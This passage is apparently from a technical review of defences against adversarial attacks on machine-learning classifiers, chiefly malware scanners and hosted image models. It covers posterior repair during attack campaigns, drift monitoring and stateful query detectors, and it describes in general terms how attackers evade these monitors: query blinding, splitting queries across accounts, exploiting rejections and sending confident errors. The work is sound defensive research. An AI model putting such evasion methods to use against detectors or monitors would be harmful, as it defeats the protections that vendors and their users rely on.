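| −2 | Clean | 0.047 | 0.086 | 0.65 | Malicious |
| −1 | Clean | 0.039 | 0.194 | 0.83 | Malicious |
| 1 | Malicious | 0.194 | 0.039 | 0.17 | Clean |
| 2 | Malicious | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.35 | Clean |
| 4 | Malicious | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.80 | Malicious |

The repair reverses every decision with a score between −2.6 and 2.6. In ordinary conditions this cuts accuracy from 93% to 79.5%, but during the campaign it raises accuracy from 50% to 84%, because most of the reversed decisions were wrong. Moving the threshold couldn't achieve this, because a threshold divides the scores into only two regions, and during the campaign the best decisions alternate across four.

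The formula gives both classes equal weight, but a scanner normally checks far more clean files than malicious ones. Echauz and colleagues note that repair may be impossible in this example if malicious inputs make up less than 6.9% or more than 93.1% of the total. The lower limit follows from the densities, which show that a malicious file is 13.4 times as likely as a clean one to score just below 0. If clean files outnumber malicious ones by more than 13.4 to 1, a clean verdict at that score is still more likely to be right than wrong, and moving the threshold gives the fewest errors.

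This limit matters for malware scanners because malware is often rarer than that. A vendor that considers a missed malicious file much worse than a false alarm can still choose to reverse clean verdicts, but it should expect most of those reversals to be wrong.

### Preparing responses in advance

The vendor can calculate repairs before any attack. Echauz and colleagues propose simulating many campaigns by drawing hard inputs from the model's distribution of errors and mixing them with ordinary inputs in different proportions. The vendor stores the posterior for each mixture in a look-up table, then sends devices the entry that best matches a real campaign. Each entry is a simple function of one number, so sending it takes little bandwidth and the model doesn't need retraining.

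For the worked example, such a table might begin like this, assuming that clean and malicious inputs are equally common and that adversarial inputs score like natural errors.

| Hard inputs | Adversarial inputs needed to reach that share | Scores at which to reverse decisions | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | None | None | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 3.3% of all inputs | −0.4 to 0.4 | 90.0% | 90.5% |
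| 25% | 19% | −1.5 to 1.5 | 75.0% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 46% | −2.6 to 2.6 | 50.0% | 84.2% |

When the campaign subsides, the vendor applies the same test in reverse and restores the original model. Delay hurts accuracy, which would stay at 79.5% after the attack had ended if the strongest repair were left in place.

Echauz and colleagues also suggest running the correction layer continuously and updating it as the score curves change. In ordinary conditions it would not reverse any decisions, so nobody would have to decide when a campaign had started or stopped. But the vendor would need a constant supply of accurate labels, and errors in those labels would directly affect the model's decisions.

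### Counting uncertain scores on the device

A device without labels can't draw separate curves for clean and malicious files, so it has to rely on uncertain scores. The patent's cruder rule, which requires 10,000 uncertain scores in a row, would almost never set off an alarm. In the worked example, 26% of ordinary scores are uncertain, meaning within 2.6 of the threshold. That share rises to 55% when half of the inputs are hard, but the chance that a given ten consecutive scores are all uncertain is still only about 0.3%.

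Comparing rates works much better. If 10% of the inputs are hard, the share of uncertain scores rises from 26.0% to 28.1%. Over 10,000 scores, that is about 210 more than usual, or nearly five standard deviations. Reversing decisions at this stage would improve accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the vendor can use the count as a warning long before the repair is worthwhile. However, this calculation assumes that the scores are independent. On a real laptop, installing one large program might produce hundreds of similar scores at once, which would increase the normal variation.

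### The experiments on digits and malware

Echauz and colleagues first tested the method on their network for handwritten digits. They reduced its ten outputs to one score, half the difference between the output for "1" and the highest of the other outputs. They then used a standard attack to force 2,400 false positives, in which the network classified another digit as a 1, and 2,400 false negatives, in which it failed to recognise a 1.

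Most of the forced errors scored close to the threshold, as the theory predicts. In a simulated campaign that made half of all inputs hard, the two curves crossed three times and the ROC curve developed a dent. Passing the scores through the posterior moved the ROC curve back up. The paper plots the dented and repaired curves but gives no area, true positive rate or false positive rate for either. Echauz and colleagues acknowledge that the measured curves look like staircases, so only the theory shows which way they bend.

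The malware experiment used a model closer to an endpoint product, a pre-production neural network for an industrial device that scans USB drives. Its developers had trained it on the raw bytes of half a million programs. Echauz and colleagues deliberately made it worse than it could have been, to make the effects easier to observe. They tested it on 4,000 newer files, plus the 1,036 altered files that it misclassified with high confidence.

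| | Clean files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test files | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Natural errors among them | 357 | 498 |
| Forced errors added | 512 | 524 |
| Error rate before the campaign | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Error rate during the campaign | 34.6% | 40.5% |

In total, the model was wrong about 1,891 of 5,036 files, so 37.5% of the inputs were hard. The posterior crossed 0.5 four times. Echauz and colleagues report that the unrepaired ROC curve lay around the line for random guessing and that the repair brought it back to a "gracefully degraded state". They again plot the repaired curve without giving numbers.

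At its usual threshold, the model flagged 59.5% of malicious files and 34.6% of clean ones during the campaign, which is better than guessing. The damage was much worse at the low false positive rates that security vendors use. All 512 forced false positives scored above 4, so getting the false positive rate below 20.4% would require a threshold above 4.

Echauz and colleagues estimated the curves from a simulated campaign and then applied the resulting posterior to that same campaign. They describe no second campaign for testing the repair. Ordinary overfitting is probably a minor problem in the malware test, because the repair depends on a single number and they had about 2,500 files per class, so a new sample from the same attack would likely give a similar result. But they didn't test whether a repair still works when the next attack produces different scores, and the look-up table depends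 on this.

The test model also fell far short of the classifier that the method assumes, which detects more than 95% of malware with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The test model wrongly flagged almost 18% of clean files before the attack began. The experiments are good evidence that campaigns can distort the ROC curve and that a posterior can undo part of the distortion, but they don't show how much a commercial scanner would benefit.

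### Confident attacks and quiet campaigns

Echauz and colleagues concede that an attacker can bypass the device's count by sending only inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Their malware test is an example, because none of the altered files scored between −4 and 4. If the device had tracked the share of scores in that interval, the campaign would have lowered the share by about a fifth by adding files only outside the interval. An alarm triggered by an increase would not have gone off, even though the model's error rate nearly doubled.

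The backend can detect confident errors only once it has the correct labels. If the labels take three days to arrive, as they might for an offline device, and the campaign lasts two, the vendor would discover the attack a day after it ended. If the vendor then sent out the repair without checking recent conditions, it would reduce accuracy a second time. An attacker who falsifies telemetry could also distort the curves.

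Both experiments also simulated very dense attacks, with adversarial inputs making up about a fifth of the files in the malware test and hard inputs making up half of the digit test. A careful attacker would send far fewer. In the worked example, suppose that 1% of malicious files belong to a campaign and that all the campaign's files score between −5.5 and −4.5. The share of malicious files in that range would rise from 0.07% to about 1.07%, a fifteenfold increase. But 9.9% of clean files also score there, so the curves wouldn't cross. A vendor would do better to compare each curve with earlier versions of the same curve than to wait for an extra crossing.

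The repair assumes that the attacker's inputs keep the same scores after the vendor deploys it, but an attacker who notices the change has no reason to keep sending inputs with those scores. In the worked example, the strongest repair makes the model pass everything that scores between 0 and 2.6. About 20% of ordinary malicious files fall in that range, so they would get through unaltered. An attacker might even provoke the repair on purpose. Echauz and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence), and they describe their method as damage control and "not a panacea".

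### When ordinary drift looks like an attack

Researchers who study model monitoring often treat an increase in uncertain scores as evidence of drift. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic text, compares the model's confidence on recent inputs with its confidence on a reference batch. It treats a drop in confidence as a sign that more inputs lie close to the decision boundary, and uses it as one of five signals of drift. Echauz and colleagues would interpret the same change as possible manipulation.

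*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to phones. After each prediction, the phone checks whether the model's highest class probability is below 0.9 and sends the result to the cloud with details such as the time, its location and the model version. The cloud then searches for attributes that the low-confidence inputs share, adapts the model to each likely cause and sends the new versions back to phones. On photographs taken from moving cars, this raised accuracy by an average of 15% over existing methods.

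Hao and colleagues designed Nazar to run without human involvement and don't consider an attacker. This could be dangerous during a campaign, because the system might adapt the model to inputs that an attacker crafted to mislead it. Its search for shared causes would still help an investigator. For example, if the uncertain images all come from one city during a snowstorm, the weather is a better explanation than an attack.

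Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, measured how retraining on an attacker's files can affect a malware classifier. They assumed that the vendor adds the most unusual recent files to its training data, with correct labels, and that all of these files are harmless programs altered by the attacker. For Android apps with the smallest alterations they tried, about 72% of altered malware passed the classifier before retraining, and about 87% passed after retraining on 4,000 of the attacker's files. This is close to a worst case, because real retraining data would also contain many honest files, but it is still a good reason to investigate a change before training on it.

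Labels can separate some kinds of drift from a campaign. In covariate drift, for example, software makers might start producing programs that are harder to classify, so more scores may fall near the threshold even though the model is right as often as before at each score. The device's count rises, but the curves at the backend still cross only once. Echauz and colleagues analyse an adversarial version of this pattern and find that no repair is possible, since the original decision is still best at every score. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker, who would need to control nearly all the inputs, but an innocent change could produce it much more easily.

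In concept drift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, for example when a new packaging tool makes clean files resemble malware. Concept drift can add a crossing to the curves, as a campaign can.

| Event | Uncertain scores on the device | Labelled curves at the backend |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files become harder to classify | Increase | Still cross once |
| Clean files start to resemble malware | May or may not increase | May cross again |
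| Dense campaign with scores near the threshold | Increase | Cross again near the threshold |
| Dense campaign with confident errors | Stay level or decrease as a share | Cross again at extreme scores |

A vendor therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether concept drift or an attacker caused an extra crossing. The vendor has to examine the files involved, when they appeared and what else changed at the time. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives similar advice for applications built on language models, where an abrupt surge in one kind of request is more suspicious if it has no operational explanation.

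Some changes cannot be detected without labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested label-free monitoring on about 590,000 payment transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in the true labels. The combined monitor detected every simulated change that affected the distribution of inputs. It missed changes in which the mix of transactions stayed the same but different ones were fraudulent. A fixed model gives identical inputs identical scores, so if the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of scores does too. Solozobov points out that fraudsters have an incentive to keep their transactions looking statistically normal.

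### Attackers who try to keep the scores normal

The more a malware author alters a file to evade a classifier, the more visibly the classifier's scores may change. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measures this trade-off on a neural network that was over 95% accurate. It compares the network's scores for malicious Windows files before and after alteration, using several measures of distance between distributions. One is the population stability index, which is 0 when two histograms match and grows as they diverge. Solozobov reports that companies commonly treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, although the rule has no known error rate.

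| Share of altered malware classified as clean | Average stability index |
|---|---|
| 3.1% | 0.10 |
| 5.2% | 0.18 |
| 22.4% | 0.33 |
| 72.0% | 0.51 |

By the usual rule, an attacker in this test could get about 5% of the files past the classifier without setting off an alarm, but 22% would set one off. At the low success rates that avoid an alarm, the attack may be weaker than the table indicates, because Acharya and Zhang counted every file that the model classified as clean after alteration, which would include any it had already missed before alteration. If the model is wrong up to 5% of the time, a success rate of 3% could consist mostly of errors it would have made without the attack.

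Every malicious file in the altered batch was adversarial, which made detection easier. If only 1% of a vendor's malicious files were adversarial, the scores would change much less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, another of the measures, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It cannot exceed 1, so altering 1% of a batch can change it by at most 0.01, however strong the attack is. Acharya and Zhang recorded no detection at 0.018. A vendor with millions of scores could measure a gap of 0.01 precisely, but ordinary differences between a weekday and a weekend might be just as large.

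Acharya and Zhang also gave their attacker full access to the model and altered the numerical features that describe each file, rather than the file itself. An attacker who must produce working malware may have fewer options, so the trade-off could be harsher in practice.

A monitor that uses more information than the final score may be harder to evade. Yang and colleagues tested attacks on a malware classifier together with a drift detector that sends the 500 most unusual files to human analysts. To succeed, an altered file had to pass the classifier and stay out of that group. They compared two detectors:

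- CADE converts each file to a short list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the centre of each known class. A file that is far from every class counts as drifting.
- Transcendent, in the version they tested, measures how far a file lies from a decision boundary. It then checks whether that distance is typical of the predicted class and untypical of the other.

Against the classifier alone, larger alterations generally worked better. On Windows files, one attack's success rate rose from 78% to 100% as the permitted change grew. With CADE added, the combined success rate could fall as the alterations grew, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Transcendent was less effective against some of these large alterations because they pushed malware deep into the clean side of the boundary, where its distance from the boundary looked normal. Yang and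 colleagues plot the combined success rates without giving the numbers, so the size of CADE's advantage is hard to judge.

The comparison is consistent with the weakness in the Symantec device monitor. Transcendent and a count of uncertain scores both rely on distance from a decision boundary, so an attacker who produces confident errors can avoid raising suspicion. CADE also checks whether a file resembles the known members of its class. However, its advantage depends on the attacker making large changes, and an attacker who knows about CADE can make smaller ones. Yang and colleagues' attackers had a tenth of the vendor's training data and no direct access to its models, so the results are more relevant to a backend detector than to one that ships on every laptop.

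## Detecting a campaign from similar queries

Monitors that count or compare decision scores don't measure how the inputs are related. An attacker who tries one variant of a file after another leaves a run of near-copies, whatever scores those copies receive. A stateful detector checks for such runs by keeping past inputs in a query store and comparing each new input with them.

The argument for this kind of detection has five premises:

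1. An attacker who learns about a model by querying it needs many queries.
2. Those queries resemble one another.
3. The defender keeps them together in one store.
4. Ordinary users don't send runs of similar inputs.
5. The defender's response gives the attacker no useful information.

If all the premises hold, the defender can recognise an attack from its early queries and stop it before it succeeds. Every premise has exceptions, some of which weaken the defence much more than others.

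Stateful detection also requires that the queries reach the defender, so it is mainly useful for hosted models, such as a malware scanner in the cloud.

### Comparing encoded images

Carlini and Wagner, who broke ten detectors of single adversarial inputs in 2017, later helped to design a stateful one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, protected a hosted image classifier that returns only a label and requires every user to have an account. Their detector handles each query in three steps:

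1. A neural network called an encoder reduces the image from 3,072 numbers to 256.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries from the same account that are closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The operator can then close the account and clear its store.

The encoder is there because pixel distance is easy to manipulate. Rotating a photograph slightly makes little difference to a person but changes most of its pixels. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder to give similar outputs for altered versions of one picture and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. The training minimises a quantity called a contrastive loss:

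L = ‖a − a′‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖b − c‖²)

Here a and a′ are the encodings of two versions of the same picture, b and c are the encodings of two different pictures, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. If a and a′ are 0.2 apart and b and c are 2 apart, the loss is 0.04 + 6 = 6.04, so training mostly pushes b and c apart. Once b and c are more than about 3.2 apart, the second term is zero and training stops pushing them apart.

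Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they all arrived as queries in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allows a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours. Using more neighbours also delays detection. With 50, the detector can't raise an alarm before an account's 51st query.

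### An example with five stored queries

Suppose the encoder reduces each image to two numbers, and the detector averages the distances to the three nearest stored queries and compares the result with a threshold of 0.5. One account has sent five images. A, B and C are slightly different versions of one photograph, and D and E are unrelated pictures. The table shows the distances for three possible new queries. X is another version of the photograph, Y is a new picture, and Z is a cropped copy of D.

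| Stored query | Encoding | Distance to X (1.1, 1.1) | Distance to Y (4.0, 4.0) | Distance to Z (6.1, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.14 | 4.24 | 5.22 |
| B | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.22 | 4.18 | 5.04 |
| C | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.22 | 4.18 | 5.28 |
| D | (6.0, 2.0) | 4.98 | 2.83 | 0.14 |
| E | (3.0, 7.0) | 6.20 | 3.16 | 5.80 |
| Average of the three nearest | | 0.20 | 3.39 | 3.47 |

The detector flags X and accepts Y and Z. If it used only the nearest neighbour, it would flag Z too, although it is normal for a user to crop a photograph and upload it again.

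The example also shows that detection depends on which queries the store holds. If A, B and C had come from three other accounts, this account's store would hold only D and E, too few for a verdict, and X would pass.

### Disguising the queries

Chen and colleagues first tested the detector on two standard attacks that included no measures to avoid detection. Both always succeeded eventually, but one set off 288 alarms in about 14,700 queries, and the other set off 6,377 in about 325,000. These counts are close to the maximum, because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag another and clears the store after each alarm, which limits it to one alarm per 51 queries. An attacker who lost an account at each alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial image.

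Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, measured how well a detector works by the number of alarms as a share of this maximum. They applied the same design to adversarial reprogramming, in which attackers make a hosted model do a different job, such as sorting medical images, by adding a specially made frame around every input. Designing the frame also takes many similar queries, and they found the detector highly effective, so the method isn't limited to evasion attacks.

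A better-informed attacker can use query blinding, altering each query so that it looks unlike earlier ones but still gets an informative answer from the model. Chen and colleagues invented this technique to test their detector. The table gives their results for one type of attack, with the share of possible alarms calculated from their counts.

| Disguise | Attacks that succeeded | Average queries | Average alarms | Share of possible alarms | Alarms if the detector used pixel distance |
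|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 100% | Not reported |
| Mild brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 100% | 263 |
| Strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 100% | 60 |
| Changes learned by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% | 12 |

The encoder is clearly worth using, since it raised eight times as many alarms against the learned disguise as a comparison of pixels would have. But the disguise still hid the attack from most of the checks, and its designers had not trained it against an encoder. They expected that such training could improve it.

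Chen and colleagues argued that even 97 alarms would make an attack slow or expensive. If the operator kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker who waited for the stored queries to expire before each alarm would need more than a year. If the operator instead kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could flush them out with random images, but this would raise the attack's total query fees from $20 to about $1,500. Both estimates assume that the attacker has only one account and that an attack takes thousands of queries.

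### Attacks that need fewer queries

Some attacks no longer need thousands of queries. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran seven published attacks on undefended models. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the Square attack succeeded every time and needed an average of 17 queries, while the SurFree attack needed 77. On larger photographs, Square needed 108 and SurFree needed 535.

These attacks have an easier task than the ones in the 2019 tests because they only have to cause some error, not a particular one. Square also receives the model's confidence scores, not just its label. Still, many attackers would be satisfied with any error, and a detector that waits for the 51st query would miss a 17-query attack.

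In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues ran six attacks against the 2019 detector, dividing the queries among several accounts. Each attack succeeded in at least 98% of attempts, and the average number of accounts ranged from 2 to 21, depending on the attack.

An attacker who will accept any misclassified image doesn't need a series of similar queries. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier was 92% accurate, so such an attacker could expect to find an error after trying about 13 random images. These images would be unrelated, so a detector that looks for similar queries wouldn't flag them. This matters less for malware, where the attacker usually needs a particular program to get past the classifier.

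### One store for all users

Later designs compare queries from all users, which removes the advantage of having several accounts. Blacklight (2022) works on images and, with some adaptation, on text. As Feng and colleagues describe it, Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so small changes disappear. It then divides the pixels into overlapping runs and computes a short code for each run, called a hash, that changes completely if anything in the run changes. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and rejects a new image if about half of its hashes match those of any stored image.

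Changing one corner of a picture affects only the hashes that cover that corner, so the rest still match. Looking up a hash is also fast, even in a large store.

PIHA (2023) uses an image fingerprint. It blurs the image, keeps only some of the colour information, adds up the values in small blocks and records how each block compares with its neighbours. IIoT-SDA (2022) protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, like pixels, and passes the grid through a neural encoder.

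| | The 2019 detector | Blacklight | PIHA | IIoT-SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images | Images, text | Images | Programs |
| What it compares | Output of a neural encoder | Hashes of pixel runs | Fingerprint of colour blocks | Output of a neural encoder |
| Whose queries it searches | One account's | Everyone's | Everyone's | One account's |
| Stored neighbours it considers | 50 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
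| Response | Closes the account | Rejects the query | Rejects the query | Rejects the query |

Blacklight's designers assume that the operator empties the store once a day. They estimate that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack they tested. At one query a day, the 17-query attack would take less than three weeks.

A shared store also changes the risk of false alarms. The 2019 detector flags a query only if the same person has sent dozens like it. Blacklight and PIHA flag a query if it matches even one from any user, so two tourists who photograph the same tower from the same spot could in principle trigger a false alarm.

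### The trade-off with false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove a limit on how well such a detector can detect attacks at a given false positive rate. The attacker they model adds random noise with standard deviation β to each number in a harmless input.

In the paper's simplest case, the detector rounds every number in an input to the nearest whole number and flags any query that rounds to the same result as an earlier one. If the input is a single number and the false positive rate is 1%, the paper's formula puts the highest possible detection rate at 95.5% for a noise level of β = 0.25, 68.6% for β = 0.5 and 38.9% for β = 1.

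The general theorem covers any encoder whose output distances stay roughly in proportion to the distances between inputs. Let K₁ and K₂ be the least and the most by which the encoder can stretch a distance, M the average distance between two harmless inputs, and F the false positive rate. The proof has three steps:

1. The detector flags two inputs when their encodings are within τ of each other. To keep the false positive rate at F, the defender can't set τ higher than K₂ × M / (1 − F).
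2. The detector catches a noisy copy only if its encoding lies within τ of the original's. That requires the total length of the noise to be at most τ / K₁.
3. Putting these together, the detection rate is at most the probability that the noise is no longer than (K₂ / K₁) × M / (1 − F).

A defender who wants fewer false alarms must therefore accept a lower maximum detection rate. This maximum also falls if the attacker uses more noise or if harmless inputs lie closer together.

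In practice, this limit is very loose. Noise with β = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8 on CIFAR-10 images. Chen and colleagues found that 99.9% of these images were more than 5 units, on average, from their 50 nearest neighbours, so M must be larger than 5. The theorem then allows a detection rate of practically 100% with no false alarms. It would constrain the defender only if the attacker's noise were about as large as the difference between two unrelated photographs.

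The experiments in the same paper are more worrying for defenders than the theorem. Hooda and colleagues measured false alarms for Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images and found a trade-off at every noise level. Both detectors had trouble on larger photographs once β exceeded 0.01, which is far too little noise for the theorem to explain. Their fingerprints probably cause the trouble. The researchers acknowledge that neither meets the theorem's condition on distances, and a better encoder might do much better.

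The theorem gives the false positive rate for a single pair of inputs, but each new input is compared with many stored ones, so a larger store makes a false positive more likely. Suppose two unrelated harmless images match with a probability of one in ten million. A new image compared with a million stored ones then has about a 9.5% chance of matching at least one, if the comparisons are independent. A vendor that enlarges its store to catch slower campaigns therefore has to make the matching stricter to keep false positives from rising.

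### Harmless users who send similar inputs

Published false positive rates may also be too low, because researchers measured them on collections of separate pictures. Chen and colleagues assumed the training images arrived in random order, and Hooda and colleagues drew random samples from two large image collections. Neither test included successive video frames or bursts of photographs taken within a second, which are among the most common sources of similar images.

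A ten-second video at 30 frames a second contains 300 nearly identical frames. If an app sent each frame to a classifier protected by the 2019 detector, the detector could flag the 51st frame and the operator could close the account. Blacklight might reject the second frame. The theorem's M, the average distance between harmless inputs, may be tiny for video.

Software has the same problem, because a developer who scans every nightly build submits a long series of files that share nearly all of their code, as an attacker's variants do. A cloud scanner would at least have to exempt exact duplicates, since thousands of laptops may submit the same installer on the day of its release. That exemption is safe because an attacker learns nothing from submitting the same file twice. Near-duplicates are much harder to exempt because the detector works by finding them.

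A vendor could reduce these false alarms by recording where inputs come from, for instance by treating frames from one video as a single query. But an attacker could then label a series of probes as a video, so the vendor would have to limit how many informative answers one video can produce.

### Signals beyond similarity for malware

Malware authors can pad their files with harmless content, so two variants of one program may differ more than two versions of a photograph. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested whether earlier stateful defences still work under these conditions, using one collection of Windows programs and two of Android apps. Their attacks added features from harmless programs to malware until the classifier labelled it harmless, which took 100 queries or fewer in most cases.

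They adapted three defences for comparison: a simple similarity check, the 2019 detector and PRADA. PRADA detects model theft by raising an alarm when the distances between queries stop following a bell-shaped distribution. In most cases, more than 60% of the malware still evaded these defences. The test was somewhat unfavourable to the 2019 detector, because its image encoder doesn't carry over to malware features.

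MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and calculates several signals for each new one:

- **Distance:** how far the query is from the closest stored query, compared with the average distance between programs in the training data.
- **Shared features:** how many features it has in common with a stored query. Padding increases the distance between two variants, but both must keep the features that do the damage.
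- **Number of features:** whether it has unusually many, compared with the training data and with the stored queries.
- **Reconstruction error:** how badly an autoencoder reproduces it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then restores it, and it does this poorly for inputs unlike those in its training data.

MalProtect uses a small model to combine the signals and decide whether an attack is under way. Evasion peaked at about 18% for attackers who saw only the classifier's verdicts, and at about 20% for those who also had its training data. MalProtect usually raised the alarm after two to seven queries.

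This is a large improvement, but stored queries may contribute less to it than the name "stateful" implies. Rashid and Such found that the most influential signal was the reconstruction error compared with the training data, which the system can calculate without stored queries. Signals based on similarity mattered less. MalProtect may therefore work largely by recognising strange individual files, an approach that Carlini and Wagner repeatedly defeated with tailored attacks.

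Rashid and Such tested an attacker who knew how MalProtect works, and evasion did not rise significantly. However, that attacker only changed how many features to add and remove at a time, and did not search directly for files that the autoencoder reproduces well. The attacks also modified lists of features rather than the programs themselves, so the evasion rates for all the defences are approximate.

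The tests also didn't measure MalProtect's false positive rate on the traffic an antivirus vendor normally sees, which contains almost no adversarial inputs. The rate stayed close to that of the unprotected classifier, but adversarial inputs made up at least 10% of the queries in every test. Rashid and Such left out traffic without any attack because they considered it less likely.

A store of 10,000 queries would also be too small for a large vendor. At Microsoft's 2.3 billion queries a day, it would cover less than half a second, so a campaign sending one query a minute would never have two queries in the store at once. MalProtect already takes about half a second to check a query against a full store, so the vendor couldn't make the store a million times larger without a faster way to search it.

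### What attackers learn from rejections

When MalProtect detects an attack, it reports that the file is malware, so the attacker may not realise that a detector was involved. Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA reject the query openly, so an attacker learns from each response whether the query was too similar to an earlier one.

Chen and colleagues considered this kind of leak in 2019. They calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits of information about the encoder from each closed account, and expected a successful attack to require thousands of fake accounts. Blacklight's shared store solved the problem of attackers using multiple accounts, but Blacklight rejects queries without closing the account, so an attacker can collect far more of this information.

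Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks to use the leaked information. To run the adapted attacks, an attacker doesn't need to know which defence is running. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks on the main tests.

| Defence | Inputs | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Small photographs | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | Large photographs | 0% | 38–100% |
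| PIHA | Small photographs | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | Large photographs | 0–39% | 46–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Industrial malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

The best attack on Blacklight went from never succeeding to almost always succeeding. IIoT-SDA was already weak, since one ordinary attack succeeded against it 91% of the time. Ordinary attacks spread over several accounts defeated the 2019 detector, the fourth defence in the study.

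Blacklight's perfect record against ordinary attacks also depends partly on how the attacks were run. Following earlier work, Feng and colleagues ended each ordinary attack at its first rejection, although a real attacker has no reason to stop there.

The defence's responses gave attackers useful information, contrary to one of its premises. Attackers could find out how similar queries had to be to trigger detection and keep theirs just different enough, so the premise that attack queries resemble one another also failed. The defence added little to the cost of an attack. One attack needed about 1,500 queries against Blacklight and about 900 against an undefended model, a difference of less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest extra cost was about $18.

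Feng and colleagues then tried to repair the defences, mostly using Blacklight on small photographs:

- **A wider definition of similarity.** Raising Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.
- **Different settings.** They changed the length of the pixel runs and the coarseness of the rounding, while keeping the false positive rate at 0.2%. At least one attack reached 99% under every setting.
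- **Different fingerprints.** They replaced Blacklight's hashes with two established methods for recognising copied images. One of the adaptive attacks still succeeded 99% and 96% of the time.
- **Two defences together.** With Blacklight and PIHA both running, success rates were between 63% and 95%. Combining them also adds their false alarms.

They discussed answering suspicious queries with random labels but didn't test it. An attacker might detect the randomness by studying the pattern of answers. Random labels would also make the model unreliable for harmless users, who could submit the same photograph twice and receive two different answers.

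The weakness probably extends beyond images. Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that replaces words with synonyms from 100% to 0%, but a rough adaptive version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time. That version had to change about 20% of the words, which might make some texts look odd to a reader.

### A stronger encoder

None of those repairs used an encoder trained to handle deliberately disguised queries. Wang and colleagues built one for AdvQDet by adjusting CLIP, a large pretrained model that relates images to text. They used a form of contrastive training so that the encoder gives similar encodings to altered versions of the same picture, including versions that an attack has changed specifically to make the encodings differ. AdvQDet keeps queries from all users in one store and flags a new query if it is sufficiently similar to any earlier one.

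In tests with seven attacks on five image collections, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, and no attack succeeded against it. Blacklight detected 49% within three queries and 50% within five, while PIHA detected 32% and 39%.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the adaptive attacks of Feng and colleagues. These succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time against Blacklight but never against AdvQDet, which detected them after about three queries on average. An attacker with full knowledge of the encoder lowered the similarity scores only slightly, and AdvQDet still raised an alarm within five queries. These results are good evidence that the choice of encoder matters, and they fit the earlier finding that encoders could improve a lot without contradicting the theorem.

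However, the paper reports no measured false positive rate, so its detection rates are hard to interpret. A detector that flagged every query after the first would also catch every attack within two queries. Wang and colleagues show that harmless images are on average much less similar to each other than an attacker's queries are, but false alarms come from the few harmless pairs that are unusually similar. Their training may even create more such pairs, because an encoder that has learned to ignore cropping and other small changes will probably treat two frames of a video as the same picture.

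To make false alarms less harmful, AdvQDet can return the stored answer to an earlier, similar query instead of rejecting the flagged one. The attacker then gets no new information about the model, and a user whose video frames were flagged by mistake usually still gets the right label. An attacker may notice that the answers have stopped changing, but this reveals less than a rejection would.

Reusing stored answers for similar files would be dangerous in a malware scanner. If an attacker hid a few malicious functions in a popular program, the altered file might be similar enough to the original to receive its stored verdict of "clean". The scanner would then pass the malware without analysing it. A vendor could reuse only "malware" verdicts, but then a developer whose earlier build had caused a false alarm would receive the same wrong verdict for every similar later build.

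Storage is probably manageable. Wang and colleagues calculate that 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes. Comparing one query with a million stored ones took 2.6 milliseconds in their test. At Microsoft's volume, comparing each new query with a full day's traffic this way would take about six seconds, so a large vendor would need approximate search methods. These are faster because they skip most comparisons, but they can miss matches, and an attacker might look for queries that the search fails to match.

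## Attacks prepared on a copy of the model

A similarity detector can't stop someone from preparing an attack on a private copy of the model, because the vendor may receive only the finished input.

### How often attackers can copy a model

In the largest study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, researchers extracted 16,500 models from a set of more than 200,000 Android apps. Searching the app packages recovered 48.81% of all the models but only 33.83% of the unique ones, perhaps because developers often reuse public models without protecting them. The researchers also tried to read models from the memory of running apps and to infer them from side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing. These methods worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

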